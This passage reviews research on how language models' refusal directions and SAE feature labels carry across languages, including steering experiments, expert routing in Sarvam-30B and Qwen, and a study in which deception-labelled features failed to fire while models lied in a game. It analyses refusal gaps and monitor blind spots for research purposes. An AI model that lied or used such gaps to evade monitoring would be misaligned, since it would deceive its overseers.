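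Ivanova did not report adding the Bashkir or Tajik direction. This is an important gap, because removing a direction is a weak test in a language where the model hardly refuses. The model refused only about 46 of the Tajik requests. Adding the Tajik direction on the other 526 would have been a better test of whether the direction can produce a refusal.

The study doesn't report what happened to harmless requests either. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* suggests that the effect on them may differ by language, even within one model. It set a floor for activations along the English refusal direction in Qwen2.5-7B and raised any that fell below it. At the highest floor, refusals of harmful requests rose by 49 percentage points in Igala, and the model refused only 6% of harmless ones. In Hausa, refusals of harmful requests rose by a similar 51 points, but the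 model also refused half of the harmless ones, so the direction could trigger refusals there without making the model any more selective.

The study's annotator read a sample of 128 answers and found that most of the apparent refusals from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were replies that showed uncertainty about the language. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, however, 92% of the apparent refusals in Yoruba and 84% in Igala were genuine. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) found a similar problem in a test where models answered after retrieving a web page. For models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, refusals made up 70% of the non-harmful answers in English but only 23% to 61% in six other languages. Ivanova's model is in this size range, so part of the improvement in Bashkir and Tajik may also come from confused answers.

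### Why a local direction can be worse than the English one

A refusal direction is estimated from harmful prompts that the model refuses, so the estimate is less reliable when the model refuses few of them. PolyRefuse has 260 harmful prompts per language for extracting directions. At the compliance rates Ivanova measured, the model would refuse about 31 of them in Bashkir and 21 in Tajik. The filter that discards prompts the model seems unlikely to refuse would therefore remove most of the harmful prompts in both languages. The filter relies on the refusal score, so the actual numbers may differ, but an average over a few dozen prompts is noisy in a space with thousands of dimensions.

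Those few prompts may also be unusual, as in Yoruba. Bashkir has many Russian loanwords, and the translated prompts include the words for "president", "heroin" and "campaign" in nearly their Russian form. If the model refuses mainly when it recognizes such words, the Bashkir direction would partly represent Russian vocabulary.

Aziz and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a borrowed direction can be better. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages, computed a single direction from ten high-resource languages, and classified prompts as harmful or harmless in six low-resource languages, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba. When they had only a few labeled examples in a language, using them to set a threshold on the borrowed direction usually worked better than computing a new direction from them. Local directions improved with more examples. They used harmful prompts whether or not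 the model refused them, so a local direction might do well in Bashkir too if researchers dropped the filter and used enough prompts.

Ivanova's activation measurements fit the same account. The Silhouette score for harmful and harmless prompts was 0.356 in English, 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.085 in Yoruba, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir. Ranking the languages by compliance rate gives nearly the same order. The pattern may not hold in other models, since Yoruba scored higher than German in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

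These scores come from layer 30, where the English direction works best. There, the Belarusian direction is closely aligned with the English one, while the Bashkir direction is almost perpendicular to it (cosine about −0.01). But when Ivanova compared all layers, the similarity peaked around layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and 20 to 25 for Tajik. Part of the apparent difference between the languages may therefore come from comparing them at a layer that suits English.

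### Literal and culturally adapted prompts

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, by Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, studies how far harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili move a model's activations along the English refusal direction. Twi is a language of Ghana, and Amharic is the only one of the four not written in the Latin alphabet. The researchers built a dataset called LoDNA from a collection of English questions that a model should not answer. Native speakers corrected a machine translation of each question and then wrote a second version adapted to local usage.

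For each language $\ell$, they computed a difference $r_\ell$ between harmful prompts and safe texts in the same way as a refusal direction. The retained component is the share of the English difference that this reproduces:

$$\text{retained component} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

Suppose the English difference is (4, 3), as in the earlier example, and the Twi difference is (2, 1). The retained component is (4×2 + 3×1) / (4×4 + 3×3) = 11/25, or 44%, even though the two differences point in nearly the same direction (their cosine is 0.98). The measure falls if the direction differs or the shift is smaller. A negative value means that, on average, harmful prompts lie lower along the English direction than safe texts.

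The table gives the retained component at layer 16, first for the literal prompts and then for the adapted ones:

| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.7% / 2.4% | −0.6% / −2.9% | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8% / 4.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | −7.4% / −7.6% | 27.3% / 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.6% / 6.6% | 1.0% / −2.2% | −1.2% / 0.5% | −1.1% / −2.3% |

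Eleven of the twelve combinations are below 10%, and half of the literal figures are negative. The exception is Swahili in Llama, with about 27% and a cosine of 0.46. The cosine is at most 0.15 in the other combinations, so smaller shifts alone don't explain the low values. By comparison, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a cosine of about 0.90 between the harm directions of English and several Indian languages in another model.

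The Swahili exception fits what native speakers saw in the answers. When asked in Swahili for help opening a fake bank account, Llama replied that it could not open bank accounts. Mistral offered to find a buyer for stolen goods. In Twi, Qwen apologized in French and guessed that the question was in Wolof, a language of Senegal. That answer suggests that Qwen failed to understand the request rather than to connect it to refusal.

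Cultural adaptation changed the retained component by only about 3 percentage points at most, and the literal and adapted directions had cosines of 0.95 to 0.996. Oppong and colleagues infer that the main problem is the mapping between languages rather than the cultural content of the prompts. However, their method makes a high cosine likely, because they subtract the same average of safe texts from both sets of prompts. Anything that distinguishes all the harmful prompts from those texts, such as being a question, then appears in both directions.

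Some of the adaptations were also very small. In the request about a bank account, the only change was replacing *bandia* with *feki*, another Swahili word for "fake". As with PolyRefuse, the result may not apply to threats or slurs that have no English counterpart.

### How much the geometry can show

More seriously, the safe texts differ between languages. Oppong and colleagues took them from one dataset for English, a corpus of translated sentences for Twi, and related collections of instructions for the other three languages. The Twi direction may therefore partly represent the difference between a request and an ordinary sentence. A low cosine similarity with the English direction could then reflect a difference between datasets.

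The main figures also come from one layer and from the last token of each prompt. Ivanova's Bashkir results show how much the choice of layer can matter. The last token may be a poor choice for Amharic in particular, because tokenizers split Amharic text into many fragments and the models often produced strings that were not Amharic words.

Oppong and colleagues calculated the probability that a model would produce one of a list of standard refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or its equivalent. The average was 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for adapted ones. They decided against having a language model grade the answers because they considered such grading unreliable in these languages. They also didn't add or remove the refusal direction.

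These percentages are hard to interpret without an English figure for comparison, because a model can refuse in many ways that are not on the list. They also don't match how much of the English direction each language retained. For literal prompts, the probability averaged over the models was about 3.6% in Hausa, which retained almost none of the direction, and 0.2% in Swahili, which had the only high value for retention.

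### Do the results conflict?

The results from Ivanova and from Oppong and colleagues are compatible because they measure different things. Adding a direction shows what a model does when a researcher moves its activations, while the retained component measures how far a harmful prompt moves them on its own. In Ivanova's Bashkir data, the local direction is almost perpendicular to the English one at layer 30, yet adding the English direction cut compliance by half. An English direction can therefore produce refusals in a language even when it is useless for detecting harmful requests there.

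Oppong and colleagues' results conflict, however, with those of Aziz and colleagues, who tested Swahili and Amharic on the same Qwen and Llama models. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts scored higher than harmless ones along the borrowed direction in every language, far more often than chance would predict. That is hard to reconcile with a negative retained component. The choice of layer is unlikely to explain the conflict in Qwen, since one study used layer 15 and the other layer 16. The studies also used different safe texts, which is a more plausible cause.

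Aziz and colleagues also found that in low-resource languages, harmful prompts were still mostly separate from harmless ones but had shifted downward along the refusal direction, so fewer of them reached the range where the models refuse. If this shift is the whole problem, a different threshold should fix it. The researchers set a new threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language. They then used a classifier based on ten directions to decide which prompts were above the threshold, added the refusal direction to those prompts, and removed it from the rest. Averaged over three models and six languages, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%.

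Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, dispute the claim that the models recognize harm in these languages. The harmless prompts in PolyRefuse are ordinary instructions that look nothing like harmful requests, so a classifier could separate the two groups by topic or wording. Balani and Panda trained classifiers on English activations and tested them on translated prompts, first with ordinary harmless prompts and then with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They measured separation with AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

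Three of these studies tested Swahili and Amharic on Qwen2.5-7B, which makes it possible to compare their results:

| Measurement on Qwen2.5-7B | Study | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | Aziz and colleagues | 22.9% | 4.4% |
| Harmless requests refused | Aziz and colleagues | 9.0% | 5.4% |
| Retained component, literal prompts | Oppong and colleagues | −1.1% | −1.2% |
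| AUROC, ordinary harmless prompts | Balani and Panda | 0.991 | 0.977 |
| AUROC, similar-looking harmless prompts | Balani and Panda | 0.786 | 0.561 |
| Harmful requests refused after correction | Aziz and colleagues | 56.6% | 32.2% |
| Harmless requests refused after correction | Aziz and colleagues | 10.4% | 10.4% |

With similar-looking prompts, the AUROC stayed at 0.93 or above in French, Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Hindi. In Amharic it fell almost to chance, which suggests that the model detects the subject of an Amharic request but hardly detects whether the request is harmful. Translation may partly explain the drop, because a literal translation of "kill" could make the question about a frozen computer program sound violent in Amharic. Balani and Panda checked the translations by translating them back into English, but that check would miss this error because a literal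 "kill" would come back as "kill".

The correction also had different effects in the two languages. In Swahili, moving the threshold and using the borrowed direction more than doubled refusals of harmful requests. In Amharic, the classifier correctly flagged 84% of the harmful prompts, yet the model answered 52% of all harmful prompts after the researchers had added the direction to them. A wrong threshold can't explain those failures. Either the added shift was too small, or something in Amharic prevents the model from turning it into a refusal.

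## Detecting harm and writing a refusal in a model for Indian languages

When a classifier detects harm in an Amharic request but the model answers it anyway, recognizing harm and refusing look like separate steps. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of this separation in English. It compared activations in Llama and Qwen chat models at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the fixed markers that follow it. At the end of the request, activations for harmful prompts that a model mistakenly answered were close to those for harmful prompts it refused. At the last marker, they were close to those for harmless prompts it answered. Activations at the end of the request therefore reflected harmfulness, while those at the last marker reflected whether the model was about to answer or refuse.

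Each position gives its own direction, and in Llama 2 the cosine similarity between the two is only about 0.1. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so we can't distinguish them by refusals alone. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave the model harmless requests, such as one about making a cake, and asked it to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The second result is weaker evidence, because a direction that promotes refusals may promote the word "No" even if the model judges the request harmful.

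In Qwen2, a detector based on the harmfulness signal caught 75% of the harmful prompts that had used persuasion to get past the model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. Such a detector might work even in a language where the model fails to refuse, provided that the harmfulness direction carries over to that language.

### A model made of experts

*Decided Upstream, Written Late*, by Kompella and Mahajan (2026), looks for the two steps in Sarvam-30B, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from the Indian company Sarvam AI. An ordinary transformer has one feed-forward network in each layer, while a mixture-of-experts model has many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. All but the first of Sarvam-30B's 19 layers have 128 experts. Each token uses six of them, plus a shared expert that processes every token. According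 to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, 2.4 billion of the model's 30 billion parameters are active at a time. Researchers can therefore also compare the router's choices between languages.

Kompella and Mahajan used English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Hindi, Bengali and Punjabi are Indo-European and distantly related to English. Tamil and Malayalam are Dravidian and, like Turkish, agglutinative. All five Indian languages normally put the verb last, and each has its own script.

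Sarvam AI devoted a substantial part of the training to the ten most-spoken Indian languages, so a shortage of text should be less of a problem for its model than for most of the models discussed so far. The company describes its safety training by type of risk, including risks specific to India, but not by language. The model may therefore have had much less safety training in Hindi or Tamil than in English.

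### One harm direction in six languages

The test prompts were 100 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, translated into the Indian languages. The pairing reduces the risk of mistaking a difference in subject for a difference in harm, which was the objection to the harmless prompts in PolyRefuse. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan computed the difference of averages that other studies call a refusal direction. They called it a harm axis because they use "refusal" for something else.

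At layer 11, the harm directions of the five Indian languages had cosine similarities of about 0.95 with one another and about 0.90 with English. Language family made no visible difference. Hindi is related to English and Tamil is not, yet their harm directions were about equally close to the English one.

The same layer contained the least information about which language a prompt was in. A classifier trained to identify the language from the activations was right 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, the last layer. Guessing would be right 17% of the time, so layer 11 still contains some information about the language. Martins and Dunn found no such dip in a small Llama model, though they averaged over whole sentences.

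The differences match more closely across languages in direction than in length. The English difference had a length of 37.4, while those for the other languages had lengths of 22 to 25, so a harmful request in Hindi or Tamil moved the activations the same way as in English but only about three-fifths to two-thirds as far. A classifier for harm was also about 7 percentage points more accurate in English.

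### The change that comes with a refusal

For the second difference, Kompella and Mahajan compared answers instead of prompts. They took the activations at the point where the model gives its verdict and subtracted the average for compliant answers from the average for refusals. This difference was almost perpendicular to the harm direction. At layer 11, the cosine between them ranged from 0.04 in English to 0.15 in Tamil.

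The length of the difference also increased greatly in later layers, from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18. Part of this growth is probably due to larger activations, since Kompella and Mahajan describe layer 18 as an outlier in activation size.

One direction comes from tokens in the prompt and the other from tokens in the answer, which makes a low cosine between them less surprising. The researchers also measured where the verdict activations lay along the harm direction. Refused and answered cases differed most at layer 9, by 0.95 standard deviations, which they call a weak signal. But if both groups were normally distributed with equal variance, a random refused case would lie further along the harm direction than a random answered one about 75% of the time. The harm direction therefore carries some information about the verdict, even though most of the change happens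 in other directions.

To see how detecting harm leads to a refusal, Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at layer 10. When they added it in a single forward pass, the logit lens showed refusal tokens becoming about 5.5 times as likely at that layer, but the effect vanished by the last layer. When they added it for every token the model generated, the model refused. They conclude that a refusal develops over the course of the answer. This is plausible for Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model that writes out its thinking before it replies.

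However, the single-pass test only weakly supports that conclusion. The probability of a refusal token at the output was around 10⁻¹⁷ with or without the added direction. The model was probably about to start its reasoning at that point, so adding a direction of ordinary size could not have made it refuse there.

### Which experts respond to harm

For each layer and language, Kompella and Mahajan picked the ten experts whose use was most strongly correlated with whether a prompt was harmful. They then compared the English set with each of the others:

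| | Layer 11 | Layer 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts shared with English, out of ten | 5–7 | 0–2 |
| Average Jaccard overlap | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Overlap expected by chance | 0.04 | 0.04 |

This could explain how a model detects harm in every language but refuses unevenly. If an English request passes through one group of experts in the last layers and a Bengali request through another, safety training in English would train the first group to turn a harm signal into a refusal. The second group would get the same signal from the middle layers but would not have been trained to turn it into a refusal.

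Kompella and Mahajan present this as a candidate mechanism but did not test it by changing the routing. One reason to doubt that it is the main cause is that ordinary text shows the same pattern. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the routing of translated sentences in four models, including gpt-oss-20b. Routing was generally closest to English in the middle layers and diverged toward the first and last layers. It also diverges for French and Chinese, yet Qwen models refuse fairly reliably in both languages.

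The overlap of 0.43 in the middle layers is not specific to harm either, since *RA-MoE* (2026) found overlaps of at least 0.41 between languages for the middle-layer experts that a DeepSeek model used on math problems, where chance would give 0.07. Kompella and Mahajan do report one result that separates harm from language in general. Experts associated with the category of harm still overlapped at 0.117 in the last layer, about three times chance, though that is only about two shared experts out of ten.

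Sarvam-30B apparently reasoned mostly in English even when it answered prompts in Indian languages, since 90% to 95% of the characters in its reasoning were ASCII, the basic Latin set. The experts active while it reasoned about a Bengali request may therefore have been largely those it uses for English. The overlap figures seem to describe how the model processed the prompt rather than how it wrote the refusal.

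Late experts can matter a great deal for some languages, though. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, blocked the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B used mainly for one language and measured its accuracy on math problems in that language:

| Layers in which experts were blocked | Bengali | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 54.8% | 86.4% |
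| Early | 53.6% | 6.8% | 87.2% |
| Middle | 84.0% | 48.0% | 86.4% |
| Late | 72.4% | 20.4% | 88.0% |

A comparable test for refusals would send Bengali tokens to the English harm experts in the last layers and count how many missed refusals this restores. The test might be hard to carry out. When Bandarkar and colleagues steered routers toward experts that mattered for a task in English, performance in other languages improved if they steered in the middle layers but got worse if they steered in other layers.

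### Two ways to trace the refusal

Kompella and Mahajan also asked which parts of the model produce the late change. They scored each layer's attention and experts by their contribution to the logit of a refusal token, using two methods. Let $c_i$ be what component $i$ adds to the residual stream, $u$ the vector that the model's last step uses to score the refusal token, and $L$ that token's logit. Leaving aside a final rescaling,

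$$\text{direct}_i = u \cdot c_i, \qquad \text{total}_i \approx c_i \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial c_i}$$

The first method, direct logit attribution, uses the fact that the residual stream is a sum to measure how much of the final score comes directly from one component. The second, gradient times activation, estimates the component's whole effect, including its effect through later components.

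Suppose an attention block writes a 3 that has no direct effect on the refusal token, and a later group of experts reads it and contributes 10 − 2×3 = 4. Direct attribution and the gradient method both give the experts 4. Direct attribution gives the attention block 0, but the gradient method gives it −2×3 = −6, because each unit the block writes lowers the experts' contribution by 2. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) points out that direct attribution is least informative about early layers, which act mostly through later ones.

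*AtP* (2024) shows that the gradient method can overlook a component whose direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, because the two estimates cancel.

| Model and component | Direct | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-30B, experts in layer 17 | −3.0 | near 0 |
| Sarvam-30B, attention in layer 18 | −2.0 | −8.9 |
| Sarvam-30B, experts in layer 18 | +2.5 | +9.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, attention in layer 40 | near 0 | −10.2 |

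In both methods' results for Sarvam-30B, the last layer's experts push toward refusal and its attention pushes against it. Kompella and Mahajan call the experts the writer and the attention the opposer. The methods give conflicting results for layer 17. Their scales also differ. Only the final scoring step comes after the last experts, so the two methods should give those experts nearly equal scores, but they don't. Only the signs and the rough ranking are comparable.

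In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the direct method misses the opposer, the attention in layer 40, which appears to lower the refusal score almost entirely through the seven layers after it. The gradient method also finds a writer in the last layer, with a score of +10.2, the same size as the opposer's. Someone who used only direct attribution would have concluded that attention plays no part in Qwen's refusals.

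These scores are averages over requests the model refused, so they help explain how refusals arise. They don't show whether the writer was weaker, or the opposer stronger, on requests the model should have refused but didn't.

### Recovering missed refusals

Kompella and Mahajan got more direct evidence by changing the model, Sarvam-30B. They took harmful requests it had answered and counted how many it refused after each change. They measured damage to the model by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

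| Change | Missed refusals recovered | Perplexity relative to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Harm direction added at layer 10 for every generated token | 65% | not measured |
| Attention in layer 18 reduced to half | 54% | 1.09 |
| Attention in layer 18 reduced to a quarter | 37% | 1.92 |
| Experts in layer 18 doubled | 50% | 2.16 |
| Shared expert in layer 18 tripled | 0% | 23.7 |

Adding the harm direction was also selective. It made the model refuse only 4% of harmless prompts, and a random direction of the same size recovered only about 13% of the missed refusals. Halving the attention made the model refuse one of 35 harmless prompts. Doubling the experts looks competitive in the table, but that test had six prompts, and the answers were garbled rather than clear refusals. The perplexity figures come from WikiText-2, which is in English, so they don't show how these changes affect the model's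 Tamil.

The 65% figure has a 95% interval of 50% to 78%, which implies about 40 prompts across five languages, too few to compare Hindi with Malayalam. In a separate test of different layers, the same setting recovered 80%, while adding the direction at layer 8 recovered 93% and adding it at layer 14 recovered only 29%.

Tracing the refusal to individual attention heads was less successful. The two attribution methods agreed on four heads in layer 18, but changing or disabling the highest-ranked heads produced no more refusals than leaving them unchanged. In most of those runs, the model reached its length limit before giving a verdict, so the heads may matter more than this test could show.

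The model may detect harm in Indian languages in the right direction but too weakly to trigger a refusal. This explanation fits the steering result at least as well as Kompella and Mahajan's conclusion that the gap between languages is not a failure to detect harm. Strengthening the harm signal recovered about two-thirds of the missed refusals, but it should not have helped much if the late experts for these languages had never learned to write a refusal. The natural harm signal is also much smaller in magnitude in these languages than in English. Aziz and colleagues found a similar downward shift in other models.

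More seriously, the study gives no refusal rates by language for Sarvam-30B, so readers can't check whether the model refuses less in the languages with weaker harm signals or with fewer shared experts. The labels also come from a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It agreed with a phrase-matching program on 38 of 39 answers, but nobody checked a large number of the labels by hand.

### What carried over to a second model

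Qwen3-30B-A3B complied with 7% of harmful requests in English and an average of 28% in the Indian languages. As in Sarvam-30B, experts in the late layers pushed toward refusal while attention pushed against it, and the harm experts overlapped most in the middle layers and no more than chance at the end.

The repairs carried over less well to Qwen. Strengthening its late experts raised refusals by at most 24 percentage points, to 59%, and the text became incoherent when the researchers multiplied the experts' output by more than three. They attribute this to Qwen's lack of a shared expert, which forced them to amplify all the routed experts together. Weakening the attention, the repair with the fewest side effects in Sarvam-30B, left Qwen's perplexity unchanged, but they report no recovery rate for it, so they haven't shown that it restores refusals there.

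The Qwen results also don't confirm that a refusal takes shape during generation, because Kompella and Mahajan ran the model without a reasoning stage. They list the right angle between the directions for detecting harm and refusing among the findings that may be specific to a model, though Zhao and colleagues found something similar in English.

### Failures after detection in other models

Aziz and colleagues also find that most failures occur after the model detects harm. They added increasing amounts of their borrowed direction in Qwen2.5-7B. Refusals rose in low-resource languages, but it took more of the direction to reach the peak than in high-resource languages, as would be expected if the natural signal is weaker.

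They also sorted the harmful requests that the models still answered after the correction by what had gone wrong:

| Model | Classifier missed the harm | Model answered despite the added direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.2% | 67.8% |

The models therefore fail at different points even when the languages and prompts are the same. A better threshold would help Gemma most, whereas Qwen needs a stronger link between the harm signal and the refusal. *HARC* (2026) tries to build such a link by fine-tuning a model to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions, both in the prompt and in the answer.

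Coupling the directions can help only where the model already detects harm, and detection may differ even between related languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* found almost none of the English signal in most of its tests on African languages. In Balani and Panda's test with similar-looking harmless prompts, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B was only 0.79 in Telugu, a Dravidian language like Tamil and Malayalam, compared with 0.93 in Hindi. Sarvam-30B's training included far more Indian text than most models' did, so its nearly uniform harm direction may be weak evidence of how other models handle the same languages.

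## Feature labels tested on Serbian in two scripts

The researchers derived the harm direction in Sarvam-30B from prompts they had chosen, so they knew what it was supposed to represent in each language. An auditor who uses sparse autoencoder (SAE) features often starts instead with existing features that a language model has given short labels, and searches those labels for a word such as "deception".

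### How features get their labels

According to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, SAEs typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, too many for people to label by hand. Automatic labeling usually works like this:

1. Run the model on a large sample of text and record how active each feature is at each token.
2. For each feature, collect the passages that activate it most strongly.
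3. Ask a language model what these passages have in common, and use its answer as the label.

If the passages contain "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", the label might be "mathematics". One method from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts features and their labels, uses 24 tokens around each peak in activity. The prompt in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also includes ten passages that do not activate the feature, which should discourage labels that are too broad.

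Neuronpedia drew the examples for one feature of the older model Gemma 2 2B from 16,384 short passages of the Pile, a mostly English text collection. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* acknowledges that automatic labels often fail to describe a feature accurately, even in English.

Researchers still depend on these labels to find features. Neuronpedia lets users search more than 50 million features and other vectors by how similar their labels are to a phrase. An auditor who finds a "deception" feature this way might raise an alarm whenever it becomes active. The alarm works only if the label is right in English and the feature also responds to deception in every other language people use with the model.

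A feature's label may already be wrong in English. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) put models in a game where lying about their role helped them win. Features labeled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive during most of the lies the researchers examined. Suppressing features with deception-related labels in Llama 3.3 70B did not stop the model from lying. The samples were small, but the result is plausible, because passages about deception differ from passages in which the writer is deceiving someone.

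### One language in two scripts

To test a label in another language, a researcher would ideally change how a text looks without changing what it means. Serbian allows this because it is written in two alphabets. The word for deception, for example, is *obmana* in Latin script and *обмана* in Cyrillic. A program can convert Cyrillic text to Latin by fixed rules, which changes almost all the tokens but keeps the language, wording and meaning the same.

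*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) first compared features across the two Serbian scripts, using 30 sentences and Google's Gemma 3 models. The features active on the same sentence in each script had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences. Overlap between the scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

A larger study, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), used 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts, with professional translations into Serbian and Russian. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased each sentence in English and translated the paraphrase into Serbian and Russian. Native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected 4% of them in English, 9% in Russian and 29% in Serbian. The main model was Gemma-3-27B, with public SAEs from *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025).

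Karne recorded which features were active at the last token of each text and compared pairs of texts that differed in one or more ways. The last column gives the overlap as a number of features, assuming each text activates 22, about the average in the middle of the model.

| What differs | Texts compared | Average overlap | Features in common, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Latin and in Cyrillic | 0.73 | 19 |
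| Wording | English sentence and its paraphrase | 0.63 | 17 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 15 |
| Script, wording and language | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 12 |
| All of these and meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian one | 0.13 | 5 |

Changing the script made less difference than rewording a sentence in English. Texts that share only their meaning had an overlap of 0.39, three times the baseline. Many of these features therefore respond to something other than particular words or letters. The same ranking held with a dictionary 16 times as large and in Llama 3.1 8B, although the overlaps were lower.

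### How often the labeled features miss

To check whether individual features' labels are right, which overlap between sets of features doesn't show, Karne looked for features that seemed to track meaning. A feature qualified on a given sentence if it was active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase, which differ in script, language and wording.

Karne then took the features' labels from Neuronpedia, which had them for four of the model's 62 layers. Claude Sonnet had written the labels used in the main analysis. A separate model sorted these labels and discarded a third of them, mostly because they described spelling, formatting or specific tokens instead of content. Each remaining pair of a feature and a sentence is one test case, so a feature can appear in several.

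If a label such as "political leaders" describes the feature correctly, the feature should be active on every version of a sentence about political leaders. Let $P$ be the set of test cases at one layer, $s_c$ version $c$ of sentence $s$ (for example, the Serbian Cyrillic one), and $F(s_c)$ the features active on it. The miss rate is the share of cases in which feature $i$ is not active on that version:

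$$\text{miss rate}(c) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,s) \in P} \mathbf{1}\big[i \notin F(s_c)\big]$$

Each miss adds 1 to the sum, and any other case adds 0. One feature labeled "political leaders" was active on the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions of a sentence about advice to developing countries, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. That case adds 0 to the sum for Latin and 1 to the sum for Cyrillic.

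In the 1,392 cases at layer 53, the features missed 7.3% of the English paraphrases, 25.6% of the Serbian sentences in Latin script, and 34.6% of the same sentences in Cyrillic. The average for the two scripts is 30.1%, about four times the English rate, and the Cyrillic rate is 1.35 times the Latin one.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic relative to Latin |
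|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

The two scripts are indistinguishable at layer 16 but clearly differ by layer 53, where the 95% interval for the ratio is 1.23 to 1.48. Labels written by Google's Gemini gave nearly the same ratios.

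The fourfold ratio is the largest across the four layers, partly because the English miss rate halved between layers 16 and 53. If the English rate had stayed at 14.8%, the Serbian rate at layer 53 would be only twice as high. The Serbian rate is also about twice the Russian rate.

Smaller models had higher miss rates. With Gemini's labels, the average Serbian miss rate at the last layer tested was 54% in the 1-billion-parameter model, 33% in the 12-billion one and 26% in the 27-billion one.

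### Shared features with misleading labels

The high overlap between scripts is compatible with the high miss rates. Even at layer 53, the selected features were active on about two-thirds of the Cyrillic sentences. A feature like that can reasonably be called shared between languages, and it would add to the overlap in most comparisons. But an alarm based on it would miss about a third of the cases it was expected to catch, and an auditor could not tell this from the label.

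Some misses may come from a signal too weak to pass the SAEs' threshold, below which a feature is set to zero. At layer 31, a typical active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, so a 40% drop would set it to zero. Sarvam-30B's harm signal was weaker by about that much in Indian languages than in English. If Serbian weakens features similarly, a lower threshold might recover many of the misses. Karne reports only whether a feature was active, so the results can't distinguish a weak response from none. Karne also points out that a broader feature may have replaced the missing one.

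Other misses have little to do with Serbian. Karne examined 60 misses by hand and found that 92% of the labels at least partly fit the feature's strongest examples, but the labeled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. For example, a feature labeled "emergency preparedness" was active in English and Russian, but not in Serbian Cyrillic, on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. Judging by the label, the feature arguably should have been inactive in English and Russian too.

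The miss rate therefore measures how consistently a feature responds to a sentence, which is not quite the same as how often its label fails. Removing the cases where the concept is absent could raise or lower the rate, because nobody checked how often the concept was absent when the feature did respond. Karne also judged the 60 cases alone and could see which script each came from.

### Selection, tokens and the last position

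The selection method favors English and Russian over Serbian. Every feature in the test had already been active on the English original, so it was likely to be active on a close paraphrase too. Karne therefore warns readers to treat the gap between Serbian and the other two languages as an upper limit. Selecting features that are active in both Serbian versions and then counting misses in English would show how much of the gap comes from the selection method.

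The comparison between the Serbian scripts avoids this problem because neither version was used to select features. If anything, the Russian sentences should have favored features that work in Cyrillic. The ratio of 1.35 is therefore stronger evidence than the fourfold gap, although the effect is smaller.

Karne suggests that scarce training text causes the difference between scripts, which grammar can't explain because the sentences are the same. Serbian makes up less than 0.3% of the pages in Common Crawl, and about 70% of Serbian usage is in Latin script, according to a 2016 estimate. The Latin version probably also benefits from text in Croatian and Bosnian, which are very close to Serbian and mainly use Latin letters. Names that look the same in English may help too, but the Cyrillic version did worse in every group of topics, including science and technology, where Karne expected few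 names.

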